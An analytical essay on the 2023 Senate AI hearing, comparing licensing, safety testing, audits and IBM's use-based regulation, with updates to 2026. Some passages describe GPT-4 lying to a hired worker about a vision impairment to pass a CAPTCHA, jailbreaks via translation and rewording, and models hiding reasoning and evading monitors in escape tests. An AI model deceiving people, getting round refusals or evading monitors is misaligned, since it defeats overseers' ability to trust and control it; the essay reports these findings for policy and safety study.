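Most of the senators had asked about made-up polling places, children, songs and local news, and a licence of the kind Altman described to Hirono would not have addressed any of these. Graham had asked about "these tools you're creating", and could easily have come away thinking that ChatGPT would need a licence. Perhaps Altman was about to explain the limit when Graham interrupted him. Altman had mentioned a threshold in his opening statement, but he did not say until Hirono's turn that current models fell below it. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* similarly called licensing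 especially inadequate if it applied only above a certain scale of capabilities.

The case for waiting is that a licence is a heavy burden, and regulators can handle most present harms with lighter rules. But it is hard to know when to start, because if AGI arrives gradually, no single model will make it clear that licensing is needed. An agency also takes years to set up.

Altman also wanted lighter rules for small companies, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change. He told Ossoff that they should work under "a different framework", and he warned Welch against rules that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. He did not want to exempt them completely, because "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

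It was unclear whether the size of the developer or the power of the model would determine who was exempt from licensing. The two usually go together, because powerful models are expensive, but they can differ, as with a well-funded open-source project, so the law would have to specify which one counts. In later writing, OpenAI chose the power of the model, which meant that a small company with a very capable model would also need a licence.

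### Graham's nuclear power plant

Graham compared licensing AI models to licensing nuclear power plants. He said people cannot just decide to build a nuclear plant, because they need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Welch repeated the comparison at the end of the first round, and Altman called it "a great analogy".

The comparison with nuclear reactors is good in several respects. A bad enough accident with either a reactor or a frontier model would hurt people who had no say in the project, and suing the operator afterwards would not undo the harm. Only a few organisations can afford to build either one, and both depend on equipment that is hard to hide. Reactors have traditionally needed one permit to build and a separate licence to operate, which matches the two stages in Altman's written testimony.

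An AI model is harder for a regulator to judge than a nuclear reactor. A reactor does one job in one place, and engineers know what a core meltdown is and can estimate how likely it is. Carpenter (2024) considered whether the government could approve frontier models as it approves medicines, and warned that a simple version of this would fit badly. It is difficult to say what the product is. People also disagree about which harms are possible, as well as how probable they are, so there may be no agreed threshold for an applicant to meet. These objections also apply to a nuclear-style licence.

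A model also changes after approval in ways a reactor does not. Marcus told Hirono about Auto-GPT, a program that outsiders built within weeks of OpenAI's release of plugins for ChatGPT. It gave the underlying model internet access and let it run more independently. An inspector who had approved GPT-4 as a chatbot would not have examined that combination. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat risk assessments after release whenever important new information appeared. Unlike a reactor, a model can also be copied, so a thief who gets its weights has the whole model.

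The history of nuclear licensing is not entirely encouraging either. The commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs, weak demand for electricity and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 explain much of this, and people still dispute how much licensing contributed. Graham himself said that nuclear power could be one of the solutions to climate change, and if so, excessive caution in licensing reactors also did harm.

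### What could go wrong with an agency

Welch was sure that Congress needed an agency, and cited the commissions it had created for the railroads and Wall Street. He then asked about the risks. Altman said the agency might slow American companies so much that China or another country moved ahead, and might impose costs on small firms that only large ones could bear. Marcus added regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Montgomery worried that, with or without an agency, companies would escape responsibility for the harm they were already doing.

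Both dangers Altman described come from too much regulation, or from regulating the wrong firms. Blumenthal worried more about an agency that could not do its job. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He said that government regulation had five failures for every success, and that this was true of the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

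His warning is particularly serious for licensing. A licensing agency has to answer every application, whereas a consumer-protection agency with too few staff can choose which cases to pursue. If the licensing agency's scientists cannot tell whether a company's safety claims are sound, it can either approve models on trust or leave applications undecided, and neither is much use. It would also need experts to revise the threshold as training methods improved, and most of the leading experts work for the companies that would be applying.

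Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) also warned that a single powerful AI regulator could conflict with other agencies, because AI has so many uses and so many agencies already have some authority over it. Officials would also find it hard to turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule. Stanford HAI recommended that companies report serious incidents and submit to outside audits under government oversight, partly because this would let the government learn about risks without drastically increasing its own capacity. That is a sensible answer to Blumenthal's concern about resources, but companies can report an incident only after it happens, and Altman wanted to license systems whose first serious incident might be catastrophic.

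### The fuller versions of 2023

Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published a more ambitious version of the proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They described superintelligence as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI, and thought it conceivable that AI would exceed experts in most fields within ten years.

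OpenAI proposed an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computation. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy a model. Companies could start by adopting its requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year, which Altman had not proposed to the senators.

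These powers go beyond those Altman described to Kennedy, but they apply to far fewer systems. The post opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below a significant threshold, and described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of "other Internet technologies". That comparison is in tension with what he insisted to Klobuchar, that AI was not social media.

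Anderljung and colleagues added more detail in July. The 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and research institutes, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They argued for regulating the most capable models separately because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread quickly.

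The scheme had three parts. Experts and other interested groups would write and update safety standards. Developers would register and report, so that the government knew what they were building. The government would also need a way to make developers comply. One option was to license the release of models and "potentially" their development. Another was to give a supervisor the power to punish companies that broke the standards. A developer's risk assessment would determine whether it could release a model freely, with safeguards, or not at all.

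"Frontier AI Regulation", a paper published two months after Ossoff's question, ran into the same difficulty with the definition as Altman. It proposed covering models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many of its precautions would have to begin before anyone knew whether a model had them. It suggested a very large amount of computation as a first approximation, but noted that better data and algorithms can produce the same abilities with less. It acknowledged that its definition was not precise enough for a law.

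### The case that licensing cannot work

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rejected licensing altogether. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they pointed out that a malicious developer can train a model without a licence. To stop this, a government would have to monitor data centres for customers who use a lot of computing power. As training gets cheaper, it would have to monitor smaller customers in more countries.

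Kapoor and Narayanan had some evidence that training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. If language models followed the same path, one that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They also pointed to Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of the time, which took 60 days to train on 384 specialised chips, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate of less than $1 million therefore assumes prices near the bottom of the range, but plenty of organisations could also afford $2.3 million.

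They accepted that licensing only the most powerful models would be easier to enforce, but thought it would gain at most "a few years of time" while entrenching the leading companies. If thousands of products use the same model, a single security flaw affects all of them, and if employers all screen applicants with it, someone it rates badly may be turned down everywhere. They wanted a wide range of academics, companies and non-profits to build and examine advanced models.

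The argument about costs is strong against any plan to keep a capability out of the wrong hands permanently, but weaker against a licence meant only to delay its spread. A few years might be enough to develop a vaccine platform or repair vulnerable software before a dangerous capability became cheap, and the licensing threshold could rise as society learned to cope with older models. The delay only helps if someone uses it to prepare, which licensing does not ensure.

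Their two complaints are also in some tension, because a licence that anybody can ignore will not do much to protect the leading companies from competition. Both could be true if honest small firms obeyed the law and malicious developers did not. That would be the worst outcome, and how likely it is depends largely on enforcement. Altman told Durbin that controls were workable because few chips were suitable and America had power over their supply. That is plausible for the largest training runs, but much less so for a model the size of Falcon.

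### Prior approval in the United States in 2026

Congress had not created a licensing agency by early December 2026, but the executive branch had begun to act somewhat like one. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model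 Licensing System* (October 2026).

Under this arrangement, the government has shown that it can take a model off the market, which is the power Graham cared about most. But its use of that power is hard to predict because Congress has not said which models need approval, what standard they must meet or how a company can contest a refusal. Submitting a model is nominally voluntary, but companies know what the Commerce Department did in June.

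*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, have it establish tests for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, is the closest to Altman's proposal. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues called this a full licensing regime and noted that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

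The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, similar to an idea OpenAI suggested in May 2023, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported in July that the original version varied developers' duties by company size. That is a simpler way to spare small firms than a capability threshold, but it would not address small models that are dangerous.

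Other proposals would let the government intervene without requiring a licence first. A bipartisan House bill from July would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three bills from December would override stronger state laws.

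A power to block a model can still be weak if the government has to prove its case first. In the autumn, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let officials stop a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. The MONITOR Act would require the company to wait for the government's approval, while Anthropic's draft would let it release the model unless the government won in court.

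## Safety tests, public scorecards and outside audits

A regulator that licenses AI models needs a way to tell whether a model is safe. In the second and third parts of his answer to Kennedy, Altman proposed specific tests that a model must pass before release, and independent experts to judge whether it had passed. Blumenthal had made a more modest request earlier that morning, for test results that ordinary people could read. Both ideas depend on good tests, few of which existed in 2023.

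### The tests and the audit Altman proposed

Kennedy had told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everybody. Altman aimed his safety standards at that case and proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. His one example was testing whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild", onto computers that its developer does not control. Auditors would then compare the results with the standards, which would include "percentages of performance on question X or Y".

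The exchange in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record is short, and it leaves a good deal open.

| | Tests before release | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The model and a set of dangerous tasks, of which he named one | The model and the safety thresholds |
| Who judges | Not stated | Experts from outside the company and the agency; he did not say who would choose or pay them |
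| What counts as a pass | Meeting a threshold; he gave no figure | Compliance with the same thresholds |
| What follows a failure | The developer cannot release the model | Not stated; presumably the agency could refuse or withdraw the licence |

Congress often leaves tasks and percentages to an agency, so those gaps are not serious in themselves. Who pays the auditor is a harder question, because a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

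Dangerous-capability tests have another weakness, because the developer wants the model to do badly. A company has every reason to get its model's best performance on a bar exam, but when it tests whether the model can escape, a tester who gives up early or supplies poor tools will get the reassuring answer that it can't. That result means little unless the tester tried hard to make the model succeed, so a law would have to specify how much time testers spend, which tools they use, and whether they may train the model further for the task. Altman did not discuss these details, but he had only about a minute.

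### What OpenAI did for GPT-4

Altman wrote in his testimony that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that in August 2022 the company began recruiting outside experts, who probed early versions of the model for weaknesses in their own fields. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that this probably affected which risks they looked for.

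Some of these experts compared GPT-4 with a search engine for researching questions about weapons. GPT-4 shortened the work, sometimes by several hours, without loss of accuracy, but its answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough for someone to obtain such a weapon. It trained the model to refuse more requests of this kind and released it. That may well have been the right decision, but the company did not publish a figure for how many hours saved would have been too many.

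The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the test closest to the one Altman described to Kennedy. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and pass work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether the model, given a little money and a rented server, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down, and found that it could not. In one exercise, the model persuaded a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites, by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC had prompted it to write out its reasoning, which included the line "I should not reveal that I am a robot."

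But ARC never had access to the version released to the public. OpenAI acknowledged that the final model had improvements relevant to the test, and that ARC had not been able to train the model further for the task. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and train it for the task before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. Altman's written testimony cited ARC's work as its example of validation by independent experts. He called the evaluation preliminary but did not mention that ARC had tested only earlier versions.

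Altman was less careful in his opening statement, telling the senators that OpenAI engages external experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing any new system. At the same point in his written testimony, he claimed only "feedback", which fits the evidence better. OpenAI chose the experts, gave them no published standard to check the model against, and kept the release decision for itself. GPT-4 had not had an independent audit by the definition Altman gave Kennedy later in the hearing.

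### What "more than 99%" measures

In his written testimony, Altman said that GPT-4 refuses "more than 99% of the time" when someone asks for content that OpenAI's policies disallow.

OpenAI tested this kind of behaviour with prompts designed to draw out forbidden content, such as advice on self-harm or crime, and used software and human reviewers to classify the replies. The 99% is presumably the share of these prompts that the model refused. OpenAI wrote the policies, chose the prompts and graded the replies. The figure may still be right, but an outsider could not have checked it.

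The figure weights all failures equally, so an obscene story counts as much as instructions for making a bomb. A model that refused everything would score 100%, because the figure leaves out refusals of harmless requests, such as when an early version of GPT-4 refused to help someone find cheap cigarettes.

A bigger limitation is that people who want forbidden content can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then

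1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63,

or nearly two in three. Real attempts are not independent, and this can make things better or worse. Some requests fail however often a person repeats them, while others succeed almost at once when the person finds the right wording. The Brown University experiment with Zulu and other rarely used languages is the clearest case. GPT-4's refusals in English agreed nicely with Altman's figure, but most of the same requests succeeded in translation. Later models have the same unevenness. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused about 96% of reworded harmful requests overall, but that rewording overturned 16% of refusals for ransomware text and none for malware code.

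OpenAI's report acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's training to refuse, still worked on GPT-4, and it recommended monitoring users as well. The 99% figure is reasonable evidence that the model will refuse an ordinary user who asks a straightforward harmful question in English. It is poor evidence of how the model will respond to a determined user, and no evidence that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

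### The list promised to Kennedy

Altman told Kennedy that OpenAI could give his office a long list of dangerous capabilities to test for. Kennedy asked him to send the information, and Altman said, "We will do that." Kennedy followed up in writing, asking for the dangerous-capability evaluations OpenAI used and, separately, for "a specific list of tests" that a model must pass before release.

Altman answered the first request by enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, the part of the technical report that deals with risks. It is the 60-page attachment in the printed record. He directed Kennedy to a "concise list of safety challenges" on its fourth page. The list names 12 kinds of risk, including privacy, cybersecurity and economic impacts, but no tests. The pages after it describe some tests, including ARC's, so Kennedy got a partial answer.

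Altman described a testing procedure instead of giving Kennedy the second list. OpenAI tests a completely new model extensively and a small change to an existing one less. An internal safety board reviews models that are likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes the company sets a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in a risk category. At other times it releases a model when its understanding of the risks has "converged" to a point it considers safe enough. Altman did not give a percentage, name a test that every model had to pass, or explain what OpenAI does when a model misses a target. He may have sent Kennedy's office more in private, but it is not in the printed record.

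The most likely explanation is that no such list existed. Altman wrote that standardised evaluations for dangerous capabilities were still "an active focus" of research at OpenAI and its competitors. That is a fair account of the field in June 2023, but in May, when a senator had asked him for specifics, he had recommended a law that depended on those tests.

### Scorecards and nutrition labels

Blumenthal was worried that ChatGPT and Google's Bard would give wrong answers to questions about drug interactions. He asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards for AI models, or something like the nutrition labels on food, so that companies would compete on accuracy. His idea did not require anyone to decide how safe a model must be.

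His example was the face recognition vendor test, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies have not seen and publishes the error rates. NIST sets no pass mark, so buyers judge the results themselves. In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST reported that many of the programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces much more often than white ones, in many cases by a factor of 10 to 100.

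Language models are harder to score than face recognition systems because they answer questions on every subject, and many of those questions have no single right answer. One overall grade would be misleading. GPT-4 did well on the bar exam but scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles in Advanced Placement English Literature, an exam for American high-school students. Someone asking about drug interactions would need a score for that subject, and it would help them to know whether the model's confidence is any guide to its accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence was a good guide before the training that turned it into an assistant, but a much worse one afterwards.

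Altman called Blumenthal's suggestion "a great idea". He said companies should publish their own test results, including strengths and weaknesses, and that independent audits of them were very important. Blumenthal had also asked about "the ingredients", but Altman did not respond to that. OpenAI had declined to publish how it built GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety.

IBM took a different position. Montgomery wrote that the company produces AI Factsheets, which she compared to nutrition labels, to help clients and partners understand how its models work and perform. She wanted Congress to require developers to disclose technical information about a model's development and performance, along with the data used to train it. That would have forced OpenAI to reveal some of what it had just withheld. IBM writes its own factsheets, however. Food companies write their own labels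 too, but the government prescribes what goes on them and can punish a false one, and Montgomery did not propose an outside check on the factsheets. (Her separate proposal for impact assessments also relied on companies to vouch for their own work.)

### Memory and ability

Marcus agreed that AI needed nutrition labels, then returned to Blumenthal's question to explain why they would be difficult. A model trains on a huge amount of text, which may include the questions testers later ask it, a problem researchers call contamination. The more of the test the training data contains, he said, "the less you can get a proper read" on accuracy.

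Suppose 60 of the 100 questions on a test were in a model's training data. The model gets 57 of those right (95%), mostly from memory, and 20 of the 40 new questions right (50%), so its label shows a score of 77%. A rival model that has seen none of the questions gets 70 right. A buyer who compares labels will choose the first model, although the second is much better at new questions, which are the kind the buyer will ask.

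In general,

score = (share seen × accuracy on seen questions) + (share new × accuracy on new questions).

The overall score here is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Someone who knows only the 0.77 cannot work out the 0.5 without knowing which questions the model has seen, and that requires access to the training data.

OpenAI had checked for this by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each exam question, then scoring the seen and unseen questions separately. On the multiple-choice part of the English Literature exam, GPT-4 got 76% of the seen questions right and 60% of the unseen ones, although only ten questions were unseen. On the law-school admission test, it did better on the unseen questions, getting 84% right compared with 64% of the seen ones. The search found no bar exam questions in the training data. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little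 effect on the results overall, and its figures support that.

So the problem Marcus worried about seems to have had little effect on these exams. His remedy still makes sense, because only OpenAI could do the check. The check also misses questions that appear slightly reworded in the training data. And OpenAI left out its results on BIG-bench, a well-known set of test questions, after discovering that parts of it had accidentally got into the training data, which an outside laboratory could not have known.

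A laboratory could solve the problem without disclosure by keeping its test questions secret, as NIST does with its photographs. This is harder with a model like GPT-4, because the developer runs it on its own computers and receives every question the tester asks. Altman told Blumenthal that OpenAI does not train on what business customers submit, but a laboratory would have to take the company's word for that. Marcus himself said later in the hearing that the public need not know exactly what was in the training data, provided that some enforcement body could examine it and run tests.

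Contamination matters a great deal for tests of refusal but less for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that has memorised how to make a poison is as dangerous as one that can work it out. OpenAI used its outside experts' findings to train GPT-4 to refuse more, which was sensible, but testing it again with the same prompts would mainly show that it had learned those prompts.

### Testing in 2026

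Outsiders now test frontier models far more often than they did in 2023. The team at ARC that tested GPT-4 became METR, an independent non-profit. Britain set up a government institute for this work, now called the UK AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Developers also test their own models and usually publish results when they release one.

No federal law requires any of this. The framework that gives the US government early access to new models is voluntary, at least in name. Three bills in Congress would set up official tests, but none had passed by early December 2026. A California law in force since January requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the results and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not set the tests or a pass mark, or require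 an independent audit, so it is closer to Blumenthal's scorecard than to anything Altman proposed to Kennedy.

Testing has also become harder. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. Testers must first find skilled people to do such tasks for comparison, and a 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days. If the trend continues, testers will need tasks twice as long by March 2027.

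The other difficulty is finding out how a model reached its result. ARC's researchers knew why GPT-4 had lied about its eyesight because the model had written out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, roughly the test Altman mentioned to Kennedy. Recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions, and the institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading what a model writes as it works.

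## IBM's proposal to regulate uses instead of the technology

Licences and safety tests both apply to the model. IBM wanted Congress to regulate what people do with it. In her written testimony, Montgomery compared AI to a wrench, which can help someone assemble a desk or build an aeroplane. The rules for desks and aeroplanes differ because people use them differently, and the wrench has little to do with it. (Aviation regulators do expect mechanics to use calibrated wrenches, but nobody asks that of a person assembling a desk, which rather supports her point.)

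IBM calls this approach precision regulation. Montgomery told Durbin that the rules should apply "at the point of risk", where technology meets society.

### The four parts

Under IBM's proposal, Congress would set different rules for different risks, so a system that helps decide who gets a job would face stricter rules than one that drafts emails. Congress would also define which uses are inherently high-risk, so companies would know what rules a product would face while building it. Montgomery suggested judging risk partly by how severe and how likely the harm would be.

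The third part was disclosure. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can ask for a human instead. This part also covers the developer's duty to disclose technical details and training data. That duty applies however the model is used, so IBM's plan regulated the technology a little as well as its uses.

Companies would also have to conduct impact assessments for high-risk uses, documenting how a system performs and whom it may harm, and attest that they had done so.

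Montgomery also wanted any company that develops or uses AI to appoint a lead AI ethics official and set up an ethics board or similar body. IBM had done both. She said its board had played a central part in the decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, given the technology's risk and the public debate about its use.

IBM's withdrawal of its facial recognition products in 2020 is an awkward example for the company. Facial recognition has harmless uses, such as unlocking a phone, and under precision regulation a company could keep selling the tool while the law restricted its dangerous uses. Few such laws existed in 2020, so the withdrawal doesn't contradict IBM's policy. But it does suggest that a general tool can be too risky to sell when its maker can't control how customers use it.

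### The 2020 policy paper

IBM had been making this argument since well before ChatGPT. Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), who ran the company's policy group, published it in January 2020. Brody and Carville (2020) reported it in *‘The next frontier in tech policy’* as a push for businesses to help government develop rules against bias.

The paper, *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed five requirements for companies: appoint an ethics official, match the rules to the risk, disclose the use of AI, explain its decisions and test it for bias. It distinguished "providers", who supply research and tools, from "owners", who deploy a model. Both would first assess each system's intended use, how much of the decision it automates and how heavily people rely on it. For high-risk uses, they would then make a detailed assessment and keep auditable records of it.

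In 2020, IBM wanted any system that makes significant decisions about people to be able to explain how it reached them. Montgomery mentioned "explainability" to Kennedy but did not include it in the four parts of her proposal. The requirement would be hard for a large language model to meet because, as Marcus told the senators, the makers of these models don't entirely understand how they work.

The other change made the plan stricter. Montgomery asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses. Hagemann and Leclerc had thought companies could test for bias without new AI-specific rules, and had wanted governments to give some liability protection to companies that voluntarily met recognised standards.

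### One chatbot, two uses

Suppose a developer sells the same chatbot to a restaurant guide and to a bank, which uses it to screen loan applicants. Montgomery contrasted restaurant recommendations with credit decisions in her testimony, and her duties would fall roughly like this:

| | Restaurant guide | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Disclose how the model works and performs, and its training data | The same |
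| The company using the chatbot | Tell diners that they are talking to an AI system | Tell applicants the same, and whether they can reach a person; assess the system's impact, including bias, and attest to it; probably monitor and retest it |

The developer has the same duties in both columns. The bank's extra duties come entirely from its decision to use the chatbot for loans. It would have them even if it had bought the chatbot to answer questions about opening hours and only later used it to assess applicants.

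For its assessment, the bank might run the chatbot on the old applications of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all of whom repaid their loans. If it approved 800 of the men and 640 of the women, its approval rate for women would be four-fifths of its rate for men. The assessment would record that gap, but IBM did not propose a limit on its size and relied on existing law instead. Montgomery told Hawley that a lender that discriminates is responsible today, whether it relied on a person or an AI tool.

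Placing most of the duties on the bank makes sense because the bank has the applications and makes the decision, while the developer may not know about the loans. If the bias comes from the model's training, however, the bank can find the problem and stop using the chatbot, but only the developer can repair the model. In her written answers to the senators, Montgomery said rules should target whoever is "best equipped to remediate problems". By that test, the developer would sometimes need duties beyond disclosure.

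### Graham and Booker

After Altman and Marcus agreed with Graham that there should be a new agency, he asked Montgomery the same question. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, she said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on what was already in place. Graham then asked whether there should be an agency that regulates the technology, and she said, "I don't think so."

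Graham then asked Montgomery whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools. "Some of them, potentially, yes," she said, and started to explain that Congress first had to define the risks. Graham interrupted to say he could not understand how she could say that no agency was needed for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". She tried twice more to describe what existing regulators could do, and then he went back to Altman.

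Montgomery was probably thinking of particular uses when she answered the question about licences, although her answer sounds like a concession to Altman's plan. Precision regulation is compatible with requiring a licence for a high-risk use, as the government already requires approval for some medical software, but not with requiring one for a powerful model whatever its use. Graham did not give her time to say which kind of licence she meant.

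Booker, who mentioned that both his parents had worked for IBM, questioned Montgomery more gently and drew more agreement from her. He used his example of cars to ask whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency that monitored AI. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she said. He then asked if she would encourage Congress to work out "the right tailored agency", in addition to using existing regulators. Montgomery said "So, yes" after explaining that she would encourage Congress to make sure it understood the technology, had the skills and resources to regulate its uses, and understood emerging risks.

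Montgomery's yes answered a slightly different question from whether to create a new agency. Existing agencies could do everything she listed if they had more staff. Senator Peter Welch, who spoke next, still counted only two of the three witnesses as supporters of a new agency.

The following week Montgomery explicitly opposed a new AI regulator in *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*, published in The Hill. She wrote that it would take years to create, add red tape and know nothing about the industries where companies use AI. She argued that existing agencies should regulate AI in the fields they already know, such as railways for the Federal Railroad Administration and cars for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. She wanted Congress to focus on "making every agency an AI agency". The one new body she proposed was a centre of expertise that would advise the other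 agencies but have no power to regulate.

In her written answers of 5 June, Montgomery again supported regulating uses of AI instead of the technology itself. She wanted agencies with the relevant expertise to enforce the rules, and opposed giving individuals a right to sue. She also asked for federal preemption of state laws that addressed similar concerns, a request she had not made in her testimony.

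IBM did not change its position on an agency, except for a few minutes under Senator Booker's questioning. Altman had also gone further under questioning than in writing.

### One tool for jokes and election fraud

Hirono raised the most serious objection. She told Montgomery that the same AI tool can write a funny joke or help with election fraud, and that she did not see how a law about uses could separate the two. She thought Congress would need to do "a heck of a lot more" than look at uses. Montgomery did not reply because Hirono's time had run out.

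Foundation models are large models, such as GPT-4, that companies can adapt to many tasks. IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, by Montgomery, Rossi and New, argued that rules suited to the risk and the context were still the best way to deal with them, and that those rules should focus on deployers, the companies that put a model to use. Montgomery was blunter in her testimony, calling it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications.

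Regulating AI by its use works for a bank that screens loans, because the bank knows what it is using the AI for. It works badly for ChatGPT, because users choose the use and can change it from one conversation to the next. OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and a regulator would have to decide how risky the product is as a whole. Judging it by the most dangerous thing people might do with it would make every general chatbot high-risk, and Congress would then be regulating the technology, which IBM's proposal was meant to avoid. If the regulator instead considered what people usually do with it, the chatbot would be about as risky as a word processor, and OpenAI would have to do little more than disclose a few things.

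Montgomery's suggestion to weigh the size of a harm against its likelihood doesn't settle this either. Even if only one conversation in a million helped someone deceive voters, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a week would help someone do so 100 times a week.

A law can punish the person who commits the fraud, and IBM's approach has an advantage over a compute threshold here because it applies to small models as well as large ones. But punishment comes after the harm, and someone who wants to create a virus will not file an impact assessment. Rules on uses also would not cover dangers that arise before anyone has deployed the model, such as the theft of its weights or its escape from the developer's computers. Altman's licence was meant to cover these cases.

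IBM's later statements have made Hirono's objection easier to understand. In July 2025 David Cox, who is in charge of AI models at IBM Research, told a Senate subcommittee that language models were "an AI Swiss Army knife" (Cox, 2025, *Testimony of David Cox*). He said that with older AI, a company collected data and trained a model for each task, usually from scratch, but that it can now take an existing model and describe the new task in a sentence.

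For older systems, regulating the use was much the same as regulating the technology, because a model trained to detect fraud did nothing else. The 2020 paper suits those systems well, but general-purpose models are harder to regulate by use. IBM's *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI* (2025) acknowledges part of this difficulty, warning that a model's risks may be hard to determine accurately when its intended use isn't specified in enough detail.

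### Unknown uses and weak regulators

Booker had another objection to a list of high-risk uses. "We don't know all of them," he said. Any list Congress wrote in 2023 would have left out uses nobody had thought of yet.

Montgomery answered in her written replies that Congress should have a way to find gaps where AI might harm consumers directly and no existing regulator could deal with it. That is sensible, but she did not say who would look for the gaps or who would have the power to fill them. If only Congress can add a use to the list, the law will soon be out of date, but if an agency can add one, it starts to resemble the agency IBM opposed.

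Even when an AI system's use is known, its risks can be hard to identify. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) found that researchers had done a lot of work on listing AI risks and testing for them, but relatively little on identifying which risks matter for a particular use. Precision regulation depends on identifying those risks. A bank can probably do this for loans, where regulators have decades of experience with discrimination, but a school that wants to give pupils a chatbot to talk to has much less experience to draw on.

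Coons criticized the plan's reliance on existing regulators, telling Montgomery that they were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they would need. She agreed. In her article, she asked Congress to give the regulators money for AI expertise and suggested that they could also learn from businesses and universities.

One of Montgomery's arguments against a new agency was that it would suffer from tight budgets, duplication and inefficiency, but a dozen agencies competing to hire AI experts would have the same problems. Her advisory centre would help by letting them share knowledge, but it would not give them new powers, and some harms do not belong to a particular industry. The railway regulator is a good choice to oversee AI on trains, but no agency is as obvious a choice to oversee a chatbot that tells a child how to deceive her parents. Montgomery herself told Coons that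 many of the issues at the hearing, such as elections, "span multiple domains".

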